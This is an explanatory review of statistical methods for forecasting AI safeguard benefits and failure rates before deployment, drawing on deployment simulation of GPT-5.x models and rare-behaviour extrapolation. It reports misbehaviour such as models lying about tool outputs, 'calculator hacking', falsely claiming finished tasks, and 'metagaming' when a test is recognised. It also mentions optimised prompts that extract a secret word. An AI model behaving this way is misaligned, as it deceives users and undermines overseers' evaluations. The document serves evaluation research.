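A better critic would not have helped much. With Qwen on HotPotQA, the agent succeeded 57% of the time when left alone, 51% when the critic stepped in, and 49% when interventions came at random moments, about as often as the critic's. If the critic had stepped in only on attempts that were going to fail, success would have risen by an estimated 4.0 to 7.7 points, because agents seldom recovered even when the intervention was justified.

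### Carrying the critic's rates to another setting

Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring $r$ and $d$ in a small pilot before switching a critic on. In their pilot, Qwen attempted 50 ALFWorld tasks and failed about 89% of the time. The recovery rate was about 12% and the disruption rate about 56%, so the break-even baseline was 0.56/0.68, or 82%. The failure rate was above that, and the formula predicted a gain in success of

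$$0.89 \times 0.12 - 0.11 \times 0.56 = 0.045,$$

or 4.5 percentage points. If the same rates held where only 40% of tasks fail, the critic would lower success by 29 points.

The pilot's rates correctly predicted a gain on the full set of ALFWorld tasks but overestimated its size. Qwen failed on 94.2% of the full set, and at that failure rate the predicted gain is about 8 points. The four variants gained between 1.1 and 2.8 points.

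The disruption rate was probably estimated from very few cases. Even if the pilot ran each task three times, a success rate of 10.7% gives only about 16 successes that the critic could disrupt. If these are independent, a disruption rate of 56% has a 95% interval of roughly 33% to 77%, so the break-even baseline could be anywhere from 73% to 87%.

The recovery and disruption rates measured on ALFWorld transfer much worse to HotPotQA. At Qwen's HotPotQA failure rate of 43%, they predict a loss of 27 points, but the actual losses were between 2.3 and 7.3 points. In one run of the HotPotQA questions, the critic disrupted 11 of Qwen's 58 successes and recovered 7 of its 42 failures. The disruption rate was therefore 19%, about a third of the rate on ALFWorld with the same model and critic.

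The rates also differ between models. Even in its best result on HotPotQA, MiniMax lost 25.5 points from a success rate of 64%, so the critic must have disrupted at least 40% of its successes. The paper also gives recovery and disruption counts for each model across HotPotQA and GAIA, but these are hard to reconcile with its success rates, because they imply net gains for GLM and Qwen, and neither model gained on either benchmark.

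These results support counting the two rates separately, since the damage could not have been predicted from the critic's accuracy alone. They give little support to the stronger claim that $r$ and $d$ stay fixed when baseline risk changes. The three benchmarks differ in many ways besides their failure rates, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of baseline risk. Vasudev and colleagues warn that rates measured on one kind of task are probably unreliable for another.

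### Luck looks like recovery and disruption

Because language models' replies vary from run to run, some apparent recoveries and disruptions are luck.

Suppose 20% of tasks always fail, 40% always succeed and the other 40% fail half the time. The overall failure rate is 40%. A developer switches on a safeguard that does nothing and runs every task again. A quarter of the unpredictable tasks will fail at first and then succeed, and another quarter will do the opposite. Each quarter is 10% of all tasks, so the safeguard appears to have a recovery rate of 25% (10/40) and a disruption rate of 16.7% (10/60).

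These errors cancel within the test, which correctly shows no net effect, but not in a new setting. For a safeguard that changes nothing, the formula would predict a failure rate of 22.5% where the baseline is 10%. In general, luck shifts the forecast towards the test's failure rate, so a safeguard looks too harmful where failures are rarer than in the test and too helpful where they are more common.

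The critic experiments suggest that this problem can be large. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA would rise from 57% to 68% if one could always pick the better of two complete attempts. If both attempts were made without the critic, a second try would have corrected about a quarter of Qwen's failures, more than the 17% that the critic appeared to recover.

To measure how often outcomes change by chance, a developer can run the tasks twice without the safeguard and count how many end differently. Repeating each task many times with and without the safeguard is better, because the developer can then estimate how the safeguard changes each task's probability of failure. The developer can also copy the agent's state when the safeguard intervenes and continue from there with and without the intervention. This removes random differences from earlier steps, but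 not from later ones.

### Averaging the effect over a new mix of cases

Qwen's results suggest measuring $r$ and $d$ separately for each kind of task. In this hypothetical example, a critic interrupts agents on two kinds.

| Kind of task | Failure rate without critic | Recovery rate | Disruption rate | Change in success | Share of test | Share of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick questions | 5% | 10% | 4% | −3.3 points | 50% | 90% |
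| Long tasks | 50% | 40% | 2% | +19 points | 50% | 10% |

The critic raises success by 7.9 points in the test but lowers it by 1.1 points in deployment. Applying the test's overall rates of 37% for recovery and 3.3% for disruption to the deployment's baseline risk of 9.5% would still predict a gain of 0.5 points. The critic rarely fixes failures on quick questions, which account for 9% of failures in the test and 47% in deployment. Switching the critic on only for long tasks would raise overall success by 1.9 points.

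Medical statisticians call this kind of calculation *transport*. If $x$ describes a kind of case and $s(x)$ is its share of the new setting, the change in the success rate is

$$\sum_x s(x)\,\big[\,p(x)\,r(x) - (1-p(x))\,d(x)\,\big].$$

The calculation requires $r(x)$ and $d(x)$ to be the same in both settings for each kind of case, and every kind in the new setting must also appear in the test. Deciding which characteristics $x$ must include is difficult. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim address this with causal diagrams, in which arrows represent causes and extra marks show where two populations may differ. Their rules determine whether a result can be carried over and which variables researchers must measure. Colnet and colleagues note that their approach is a worst-case analysis, because it allows any variable to change the treatment's effect.

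The list of characteristics needed may be shorter for risk differences, as Colnet and colleagues proved. In their simulation of a continuous outcome, predicting outcomes in the new population required four characteristics, while predicting the average difference treatment made required only two. This advantage can disappear for counts of failures prevented and caused, because anything that changes baseline risk also changes how many failures the safeguard can prevent or cause.

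### Combining several tests for a chosen deployment

Issa Dahabreh and colleagues extended transport to several trials at once, an approach they call *causally interpretable meta-analysis*. The researcher chooses the population that matters, then averages the effects from the trials over that population's characteristics. Shi, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causally-interpretable meta-analysis using aggregate data* that ordinary pooling can produce an average that applies to no real population.

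The original method needs every patient's records, which companies and hospitals often can't share. Shi and colleagues adapted it to use published summaries, such as a drug's effect in patients with and without diabetes and the share of patients who have diabetes. They look for a formula that links patients' characteristics to the drug's effect and reproduces all the published results at once.

They applied it to four trials of SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of heart-failure drugs. In these trials, 23% to 31% of patients had previously been in hospital for heart failure, compared with 9% of the 383,896 patients in a British database. The trials found 32 to 54 fewer deaths or hospital stays per 1,000 patients. The estimate for the British patients was 34 fewer (95% interval 24 to 45). This estimate ranged from 26 to 73 across groups defined by earlier hospital stays, diabetes and how well the heart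 pumps.

The estimate assumes that these three characteristics capture every relevant difference between the populations. If British patients had a lower baseline risk than trial patients with the same characteristics, the drug would probably prevent fewer events than predicted. The method did well in simulations, where its 95% intervals contained the true effect 93.5% to 95.9% of the time in the main tests with five trials. But in the data Shi and colleagues generated, patients with the same characteristics benefited equally everywhere, so the simulations did not test whether the assumption is realistic.

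Vo, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of aggregated data in causally interpretable meta-analysis by inverse weighting*, combine full patient records from some trials with summaries from others. They give more weight to patients who resemble those in the trial with only a summary, so that the weighted averages match that trial's published averages. An AI developer could do something similar with its own logs and a competitor's published description of its users.

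Vo and colleagues also point out that reweighting corrects only for mix shift, not for differences in the treatment, such as the dose or how many patients take the drug. Similarly, an AI critic with a different threshold, or one attached to a different agent, is in effect a different treatment.

### When nobody knows which characteristics matter

Critics of this approach object that researchers seldom know every characteristic that changes an effect, and may not have measured the ones they do know. Colnet and colleagues concede that it may be unrealistic to expect data on all the relevant variables in both populations. AI developers face the same problem. Before the critic experiments, few people would have thought to record how easily an agent gets stuck undoing its own actions, yet this was a large part of why MiniMax did so badly.

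Defenders can reply that ordinary pooling and constant ratios also depend implicitly on these unknown characteristics. Stating the assumption makes it testable. A developer with two test settings can adjust for the mix of cases and use results from one setting to predict the safeguard's effect in the other. A large remaining error would show that something important is missing, although a good match between two hostile tests would be weak evidence about ordinary use.

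Developers can also calculate how wrong the measured rates would have to be to change a decision. Suppose a safeguard recovers 75% of failures and disrupts 0.5% of successes in a test. At a baseline risk of 5%, it would still help unless the disruption rate in deployment were above 3.9%, nearly eight times the measured rate. At a baseline of 1%, a disruption rate of 0.76% would cancel the benefit. Developers can therefore decide to use the safeguard at the 5% baseline without knowing much about what causes disruptions, but at 1% they need a pilot on the deployment's own tasks.

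## The view that tests should sample deployment itself

All the methods so far correct the result of a test that has the wrong mix of cases. Some researchers would rather draw the test cases from real use. If a developer picks 100,000 conversations at random from its own traffic, hostile requests, homework questions and small talk appear in roughly the proportions users send them. The failure rate in the sample then estimates the failure rate in use. The developer doesn't have to sort requests into kinds, choose between a risk ratio and an odds ratio, or know the base rate in advance.

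An unreleased model has no traffic to sample, so Williams and colleagues at OpenAI reuse conversations with the previous model, a method they call deployment simulation.

### How deployment simulation works

The procedure has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete everything after it. What remains is the *prefix*.
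2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
3. Search these replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet, and add any discoveries to the list of categories.
4. Fix a grading instruction for each category. A language model grades every reply, and the share that fails is the forecast.
5. After release, grade a sample of the new model's real replies with the same instructions, and compare.

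If 20 of 200,000 regenerated replies contain harassment, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. The standard error from chance alone is about 22% of that rate (one divided by the square root of 20).

The method regenerates only one reply per conversation, so it misses anything that develops over several exchanges with the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

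A developer could use the same prefixes to measure a safeguard's benefit by generating each reply with the safeguard on and off. That would give recovery and disruption rates for the deployment's own cases, although replies would still vary by chance.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories, 11 for disallowed content and nine for behaviour such as lying about what a tool returned.

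They registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered final forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

The simulation was compared with two other methods, one based on OpenAI's challenging prompts and one that assumed each category would keep the previous model's rate.

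A developer may first want to know whether a failure will become more or less common. Among disallowed-content categories whose rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts were for extremism, where they produced no failures in any model and so predicted no change. With smaller changes included, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

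Predicting the size of each rate is harder. Across 60 combinations of category and model, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. But some categories are always far more common than others, and any forecast that preserves those differences will correlate well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that nothing changes, with a median error of about 1.5-fold for both. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, gives the same median error for the simulation across all the models.

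The table shows six of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Simulation | Previous model's rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The simulation's predicted rate was too low by a factor of 21, while a forecast based on the previous model's rate was too low by a factor of only about three. The simulation did better on lying about tools, where it predicted a threefold increase that the other forecast missed entirely.

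In the registered test, a forecast scored well if it assigned a high probability to the observed number of failures. The simulation beat the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories but had a slightly worse average score (p = 0.66), so the experiment doesn't support the claim that the simulation is better overall. The simulation scored better than the challenging-prompt forecasts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't count this result as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the challenging-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

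The simulation had a smaller multiplicative error than last month's rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Large changes matter most to a release decision, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories will have them, and so can't rely on the simulation for those categories and last month's rates for the rest.

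The automated search for new misbehaviour has passed only a small test. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a retrospective search of simulated conversations showed that the method would have found it before release. It was the only significant new misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in this ChatGPT traffic, and it was fairly common, so the result is weak evidence that the search would find subtler problems.

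### What a hard test can predict with enough history

The challenging-prompt forecasts were more sophisticated than raw test scores. For each category $c$, Williams and colleagues fitted a line to the results of three earlier models:

$$\log q_c = \alpha_c \log x_c + \beta_c.$$

Here $x_c$ is a model's failure rate on the challenging prompts and $q_c$ is its failure rate in use. This resembles the earlier line-fitting between two tests, with the deployment as the second test. To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, they replaced each rate of $K$ failures in $N$ cases with $(K+\tfrac12)/(N+1)$.

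For violence, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 failed on 9.1%, 14.5% and 9.1% of the test prompts, and had 7.7, 11.3 and 11.4 failures per 100,000 replies in deployment. The line fitted to these three models has a slope of about 0.4. GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the prompts, which the line converts to about 12 failures per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 13.7, so the conversion removed almost all of the 1,234-fold gap between the test and deployment rates.

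Seven of the nine fitted forecasts came within a factor of about 2.1 of the actual rate. The other two were too low, at 0.7 for non-violent wrongdoing, where the actual rate was 11.4, and 0.1 for extremism, where it was 4.6. GPT-5.4 hadn't failed any challenging prompts in either category. A hard test seems able to predict failure rates in use fairly well if the model fails some of its prompts and the developer knows how earlier models' scores compared with their failure rates in use.

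However, each line has two parameters fitted to only three models, so the lines are unreliable. For violent wrongdoing, the slope is about −0.6, which implies that models that fail the test more often fail less often in use. The forecast from that line was still only 1.5 times too high, because the rate had not changed much.

### Changed traffic and an unrealistic environment

A simulation can go wrong because users' requests have changed since the old conversations (mix shift), or because the new model behaves differently in the simulated environment than in the live product (conditional shift). To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies to its own conversations.

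Let $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ be the failure rate when GPT-5.4 continues GPT-5.2's conversations, $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ the rate when it continues its own, and $r(5.4)$ the rate in the live product. Then

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the error from changed traffic, and the second is the error from the environment. They can offset each other, for example if the traffic error doubles a forecast and the environment error halves it.

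The environment caused most of the large errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Changed traffic can therefore explain only a small part of the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, a failure that depends on how the browser tool works. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that their software for generating replies differed from the live product's, and they say they have since fixed this. That is encouraging for the method, but we don't yet know how much the next forecasts will improve.

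Traffic also changes while a model is in service. In a typical category, the failure rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from changes to the system prompt, the instructions that OpenAI gives the model. It is still a reason to use the most recent conversations, whereas the GPT-5.4 forecasts used conversations from a longer period.

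### Whether a model can recognise the simulation

Real conversations also lack many of the cues that identify a test. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all the conventional tests but classed only 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.38% of real ones as evaluations. The real conversations it mistook for tests came mostly from users trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

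Williams and colleagues also looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how overseers will judge a reply. It appeared in 62% to 76% of samples from two groups of alignment tests and in 0.12% of real conversations. On this and both other measures of awareness, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones. Automated monitors were more likely to judge that such reasoning had influenced the model's decisions in the alignment tests than in the simulations. This is some evidence that recognising a test changes behaviour, although it relies on a monitor's interpretation of the model's written reasoning.

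The comparison used GPT-5.2 to continue GPT-5.2's own conversations. Before a release, however, the candidate model has to continue conversations that another model began, and it might detect that the earlier replies don't sound like its own.

### Agents that use tools

Simulation is harder for an agent that edits files or sends requests over a network. The files may have changed since the original conversation, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

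Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the coding agent Codex. The second model could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

To test realism, they showed another model, the judge, a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with all of them, where 50% is chance. The judge and the tool simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so a different judge might detect differences that this one missed. When GPT-5.4 continued its own sessions, it misbehaved at rates close to the real ones.

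### A public substitute for private conversations

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's private traffic, but they can take conversation prefixes from WildChat. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The predicted failure rates had an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold when using OpenAI's recent conversations. The WildChat results also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

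These errors are surprisingly small, given that the conversations date from 2023 and 2024, when users were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, added two more OpenAI models to the comparison and found that 95% of forecasts came within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the actual rate. GPT-5.1 even showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at a rate similar to its rate in deployment, although the models in the original conversations had never done this.

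The forecasts were much worse for six categories linked to agents and tools, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Multiplicative errors there were about 37 times larger on average than in the other categories, though a few enormous misses probably inflate that average. The forecasts were weak in these categories because about two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

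Sheahan and Carroll also compared results from ordinary conversations with those from a hostile test. They had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour such as deception. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order.

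One explanation is that whatever makes a model safe in ordinary use also makes it safe under pressure. Sheahan and Carroll suggest a more cautious explanation, that common faults such as excessive compliance and made-up facts also drive much of the Petri score. On either explanation, the agreement is about rankings and doesn't show how to convert a Petri score into a failure rate in ordinary use.

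### How many cases a rare failure needs

Sampling from deployment removes the problem of a distorted mix, but it makes rare failures expensive to find. If a failure occurs in a share $p$ of cases, the chance of seeing at least one in $n$ independent cases is $1-(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 95% gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

Measuring the failure rate $p$ takes far more cases than observing a single failure. Reducing the standard error to 10% of $p$ requires about 100 failures, and so about $100/p$ cases.

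| Failure rate | Cases for a 95% chance of seeing one | Cases to measure the rate to within about 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 billion |

OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one failure in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing it, yet a service with a billion conversations would have about a hundred such failures.

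### What a clean result can establish

Suppose a test finds no failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, calculates how much this should change anyone's mind. She compares two hypotheses, a higher harm rate $p_u$ and a lower one $p_s$. The probability of $n$ clean replies under the first, divided by the probability under the second, is

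$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

A value of 0.5 means a clean result halves the odds of the higher rate, and a value of 1 means it leaves those odds unchanged.

On a test of 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, a model with a 1% harm rate is 0.07 times as likely to produce no failures as a model with a 0.5% rate. A clean result therefore cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of nearly 14. When the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and a clean result barely changes the odds. Small tests are quite informative about harm rates around 1%. A clean result on 138 prompts halves the odds of 1% against 0.5%, and a clean result on 458 cuts them tenfold. With 299 prompts, a model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of passing without a failure.

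Finding only one failure in 520 prompts can be reassuring. A 1% failure rate would produce about five failures and a 0.5% rate between two and three, so the result fits the lower rate better.

For rarer harms, the required number of prompts grows in proportion to $1/p$. With a limit of 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds once the higher rate falls below about 1.4 per 100,000. Kaur concludes that developers should then look for other kinds of evidence instead of building bigger benchmarks.

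Skilled attacks can help a developer decide whether a model is safe, even though they don't measure how often users will meet a failure. Suppose an attack would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed attempt reduces the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. A passive test for a 0.1% harm rate would need about 4,400 clean replies to do the same. But if the attack succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models, its failure provides no evidence about which kind the model is, however high its success rate.

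These calculations assume that trials are independent and that the harm rate in the test has a clear link to the harm rate in deployment. A model that behaves well because it recognises the test would violate both assumptions.

### Oversampling risky cases and reweighting

A developer can also sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for this afterwards. Williams and colleagues suggest this for future versions of deployment simulation. If conversation $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in deployment and $g(x)$ in the skewed sample, each sampled conversation gets the weight $p(x)/g(x)$:

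$$\hat F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{g(x_i)}\, y_i,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call this importance sampling. With a few fixed groups of conversations, it reduces to the reweighting by kind of input described earlier.

In a hypothetical deployment, a lightweight classifier marks 0.1% of conversations as risky. The model fails on 5% of those and on 0.001% of the rest, so the overall failure rate is 6 per 100,000. The developer can grade 100,000 replies.

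| Sample | Expected failures found | Unweighted rate per 100,000 | Weighted rate per 100,000 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 50,000 risky, 50,000 other | 2,500 | 2,500 | 6 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 risky, 90,000 other | 501 | 501 | 6 | 1.1 |

The second sample would overstate the failure rate more than 400-fold without the weights, but with them its estimate is more precise than one from a random sample of the same size. Although the third sample contains a fifth as many failures as the second, its estimate is even more precise because most of the remaining uncertainty is about the conversations that the classifier labeled safe.

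Those conversations are also the method's weak point. The second sample has a 61% chance of containing no failures among its 50,000 "other" conversations, in which case the estimate would miss one sixth of the true rate. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, object that the skewed sample must cover every region where failures occur, and that building one usually requires the information the test was supposed to provide. The method also requires the tester to cause many failures, which may be unacceptable if each one does real damage.

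### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A test with no failures may still contain warning signs, because language models often give different replies to the same prompt. One prompt might produce a harmful reply once in a thousand attempts and another once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the riskiest prompts in a small test to predict how risky the worst prompt in a much larger deployment will be.

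They call the share of harmful replies to a prompt its *elicitation probability*, $p$. The forecast has three steps:

1. Estimate $p$ for every prompt in the test and convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of prompts that score above $\psi$, and fit a straight line, $\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, with a negative slope $a$.
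3. For a deployment with $n$ prompts, find the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Setting $S = 1/n$ gives

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}.$$

The line implies that $-\ln p_n$ shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. Between these two points, $-\ln p_n$ falls from 9.21 to 6.91, so it is multiplied by 0.75. Applying the same factor again gives the last two rows.

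| Number of prompts | $-\ln p_n$ | Elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |

The forecast also gives the chance of at least one harmful reply, $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$. This can be high even when each prompt is unlikely to cause harm. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is 63%.

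The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the deployment prompts, that the scores follow a straight line in the extreme tail, and that the test is large enough to reach that tail. Jones and colleagues take the straight line from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Many but not all distributions have such tails.

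For the main experiments, a model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers made forecasts from small subsets and checked them against larger ones. Two of their accuracy figures are easy to confuse:

- When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk.
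- When they forecast the riskiest prompt across all their settings, with tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, 72% came within a factor of ten.

The average error in the second set was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Since 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by more than three on average.

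Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate from a model's internal probabilities, but real harm can be worded in many ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers generated at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts for each substance and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were correct about whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time.

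### Why the extrapolation errs in both directions

Schwarzer and Niekum derived this method's errors mathematically. It typically predicts too much risk, even when the tail is perfectly straight. This is partly because noise in the ten highest scores flattens the fitted line, as it does in meta-regression, and dividing by a slope that is too flat makes the forecast too extreme.

On a straight tail, the forecast for a deployment 100 times the size of the test is too high, on average, by as much as if the deployment were assumed to be about 4.6 times larger than it is. For a deployment 1,000 times the size of the test, that factor is nearly ten. This bias is on the side of caution. Jones and colleagues had noticed something similar in an experiment on automated attacks, where their forecasts were slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated.

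The dangerous error occurs when a rare type of failure is absent from the test. If a share $\varepsilon$ of prompts belongs to that type, the chance that a test of $m$ prompts contains none and a deployment of $N$ prompts contains at least one is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^m\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^N\right].$$

If one prompt in 10,000 is such a prompt, there is a 90% chance that a test of 1,000 prompts contains none of them and a deployment of 100,000 contains at least one. The line then describes only the ordinary failures and can greatly underestimate the worst ones.

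Schwarzer and Niekum demonstrated this with a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, told never to reveal a secret word. A few of the prompts contained strings of text the researchers had optimised to extract it. In one illustration, the forecast probability that the worst prompt would extract the word was about 35%, but the actual probability was about 93%.

Their remedy is to train the model so that its failures are easier to forecast, while blocking changes that would achieve this by making failures worse. On new secret words, the training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made leaks much rarer. With a larger model, Qwen3-8B, three runs reduced the error only 1.4-fold on average, partly because the untrained model's forecasts were already better. The researchers chose how rare the dangerous prompts would be, so the experiments don't show how often real traffic contains such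 a rare group. In WildChat, the shape of the tail varied greatly with the quantity measured and the sample size.

### Changing users, private data and fallible graders

Critics can object that future traffic will differ from past traffic. New tools, news events, school terms and features change what people ask, and attackers adapt to each new model. Defenders can answer that changed traffic caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold for GPT-5.4, and that more recent conversations might reduce these errors. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar models in the same product. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. If a new model were the first that could operate a user's computer, the old conversations would contain few requests to do so. A company with no product yet has no conversations to reuse,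 though it could collect some in a small trial, as Jones and colleagues suggest.

Another objection is that only the developer can run the best version of the test, so outsiders have to trust its results. WildChat, a public dataset of chats, partly answers this objection for ordinary conversations. But it may suit OpenAI's models unusually well, since its users were talking to older OpenAI models, and only the other companies can check it against their own traffic. Sheahan and Carroll want AI companies to validate public collections of consenting users' conversations, including conversations with agents, against their private data.

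The graders' mistakes are harder to detect. Williams and colleagues used the same grader before and after release, so a grader that missed half of all failures would halve both the forecast and the measured rate, and the two would still match. The reported errors therefore measure how well the simulation predicts the grader's later verdicts. False alarms also matter when failures are this rare, because a false-positive rate of 0.01% would add 10 apparent failures per 100,000 replies, almost as many as the grader recorded for non-violent wrongdoing. Correcting for this with the formula for judges' errors would require very many human labels.

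OpenAI had validated these graders for earlier safety documents. But for many kinds of misbehaviour, the graders rely on the model's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see and which may be less clear in future models. Sheahan and Carroll repeated their WildChat forecasts without giving the grader that reasoning. The average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty, where the grade depends on whether the model was actually uncertain, roughly tripled.

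## Whether detection rates hold when failures become rarer

Reweighting a detector's results to a new base rate works only if its detection rate and false-positive rate stay the same when attacks become rarer. For software that scores each session separately, rarity alone can't change either rate, because a session's score doesn't depend on how many other sessions are attacks. If a tester randomly deletes nine tenths of the attacks in a test set, the detector will still catch about the same share of the rest.

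A deployment with few attacks usually differs from a test in other ways too. Its attacks may be harder to recognise, and its harmless sessions may look more or less suspicious than those in the test. Reviewers may also search differently once they notice that they rarely find anything.

### Borderline cases and the spectrum effect

Medical researchers use the term *spectrum effect* for differences in a test's performance between groups of patients. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains it with diseases that doctors define by a cut-off, such as a blood glucose level for diabetes. A slightly inaccurate test often misclassifies people close to the cut-off, but seldom those far from it. If the whole population has lower glucose, fewer people have diabetes, and those who do are mostly just above the cut-off,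 so the test misses a larger share of them. Most healthy people are then far below the cut-off, so the test gives fewer false alarms.

Harmful requests to a chatbot may follow the same pattern. Suppose each request has a true level of harm, which varies between requests with a standard deviation of 1. A request counts as harmful if its level is above zero. A detector measures this level with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.5, and flags every request it measures above zero. The table shows what happens when the average level of harm falls and nothing else changes.

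| Share of requests that are harmful | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision | Precision predicted from the first row's rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 14.8% | 85% | 85% |
| 2.3% | 73% | 2.1% | 45% | 12% |
| 0.13% | 69% | 0.27% | 25% | 0.8% |

The detector and its threshold are the same in every row, but applying the first row's rates to the other rows would overestimate how many harmful requests the detector catches and greatly overestimate how many false alarms it raises.

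According to Usher-Smith and colleagues, the two rates are independent of prevalence (how common the disease is) only under strict conditions that rarely hold, such as the disease having no borderline cases. The spectrum effect is probably larger for detectors of harmful content than for detectors of hijacked agents, because whether a reply counts as harassment is often a matter of degree, and there are few borderline cases of an agent sending money to an attacker.

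### Evidence from medical tests

Real medical tests show the same pattern on average. In 6,909 studies from 552 Cochrane meta-analyses, the odds of catching a true case were 1.47 times as high in the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence as in the quarter with the lowest (95% interval 1.37 to 1.58). The odds of correctly clearing a healthy person were 0.47 times as high (0.44 to 0.51).

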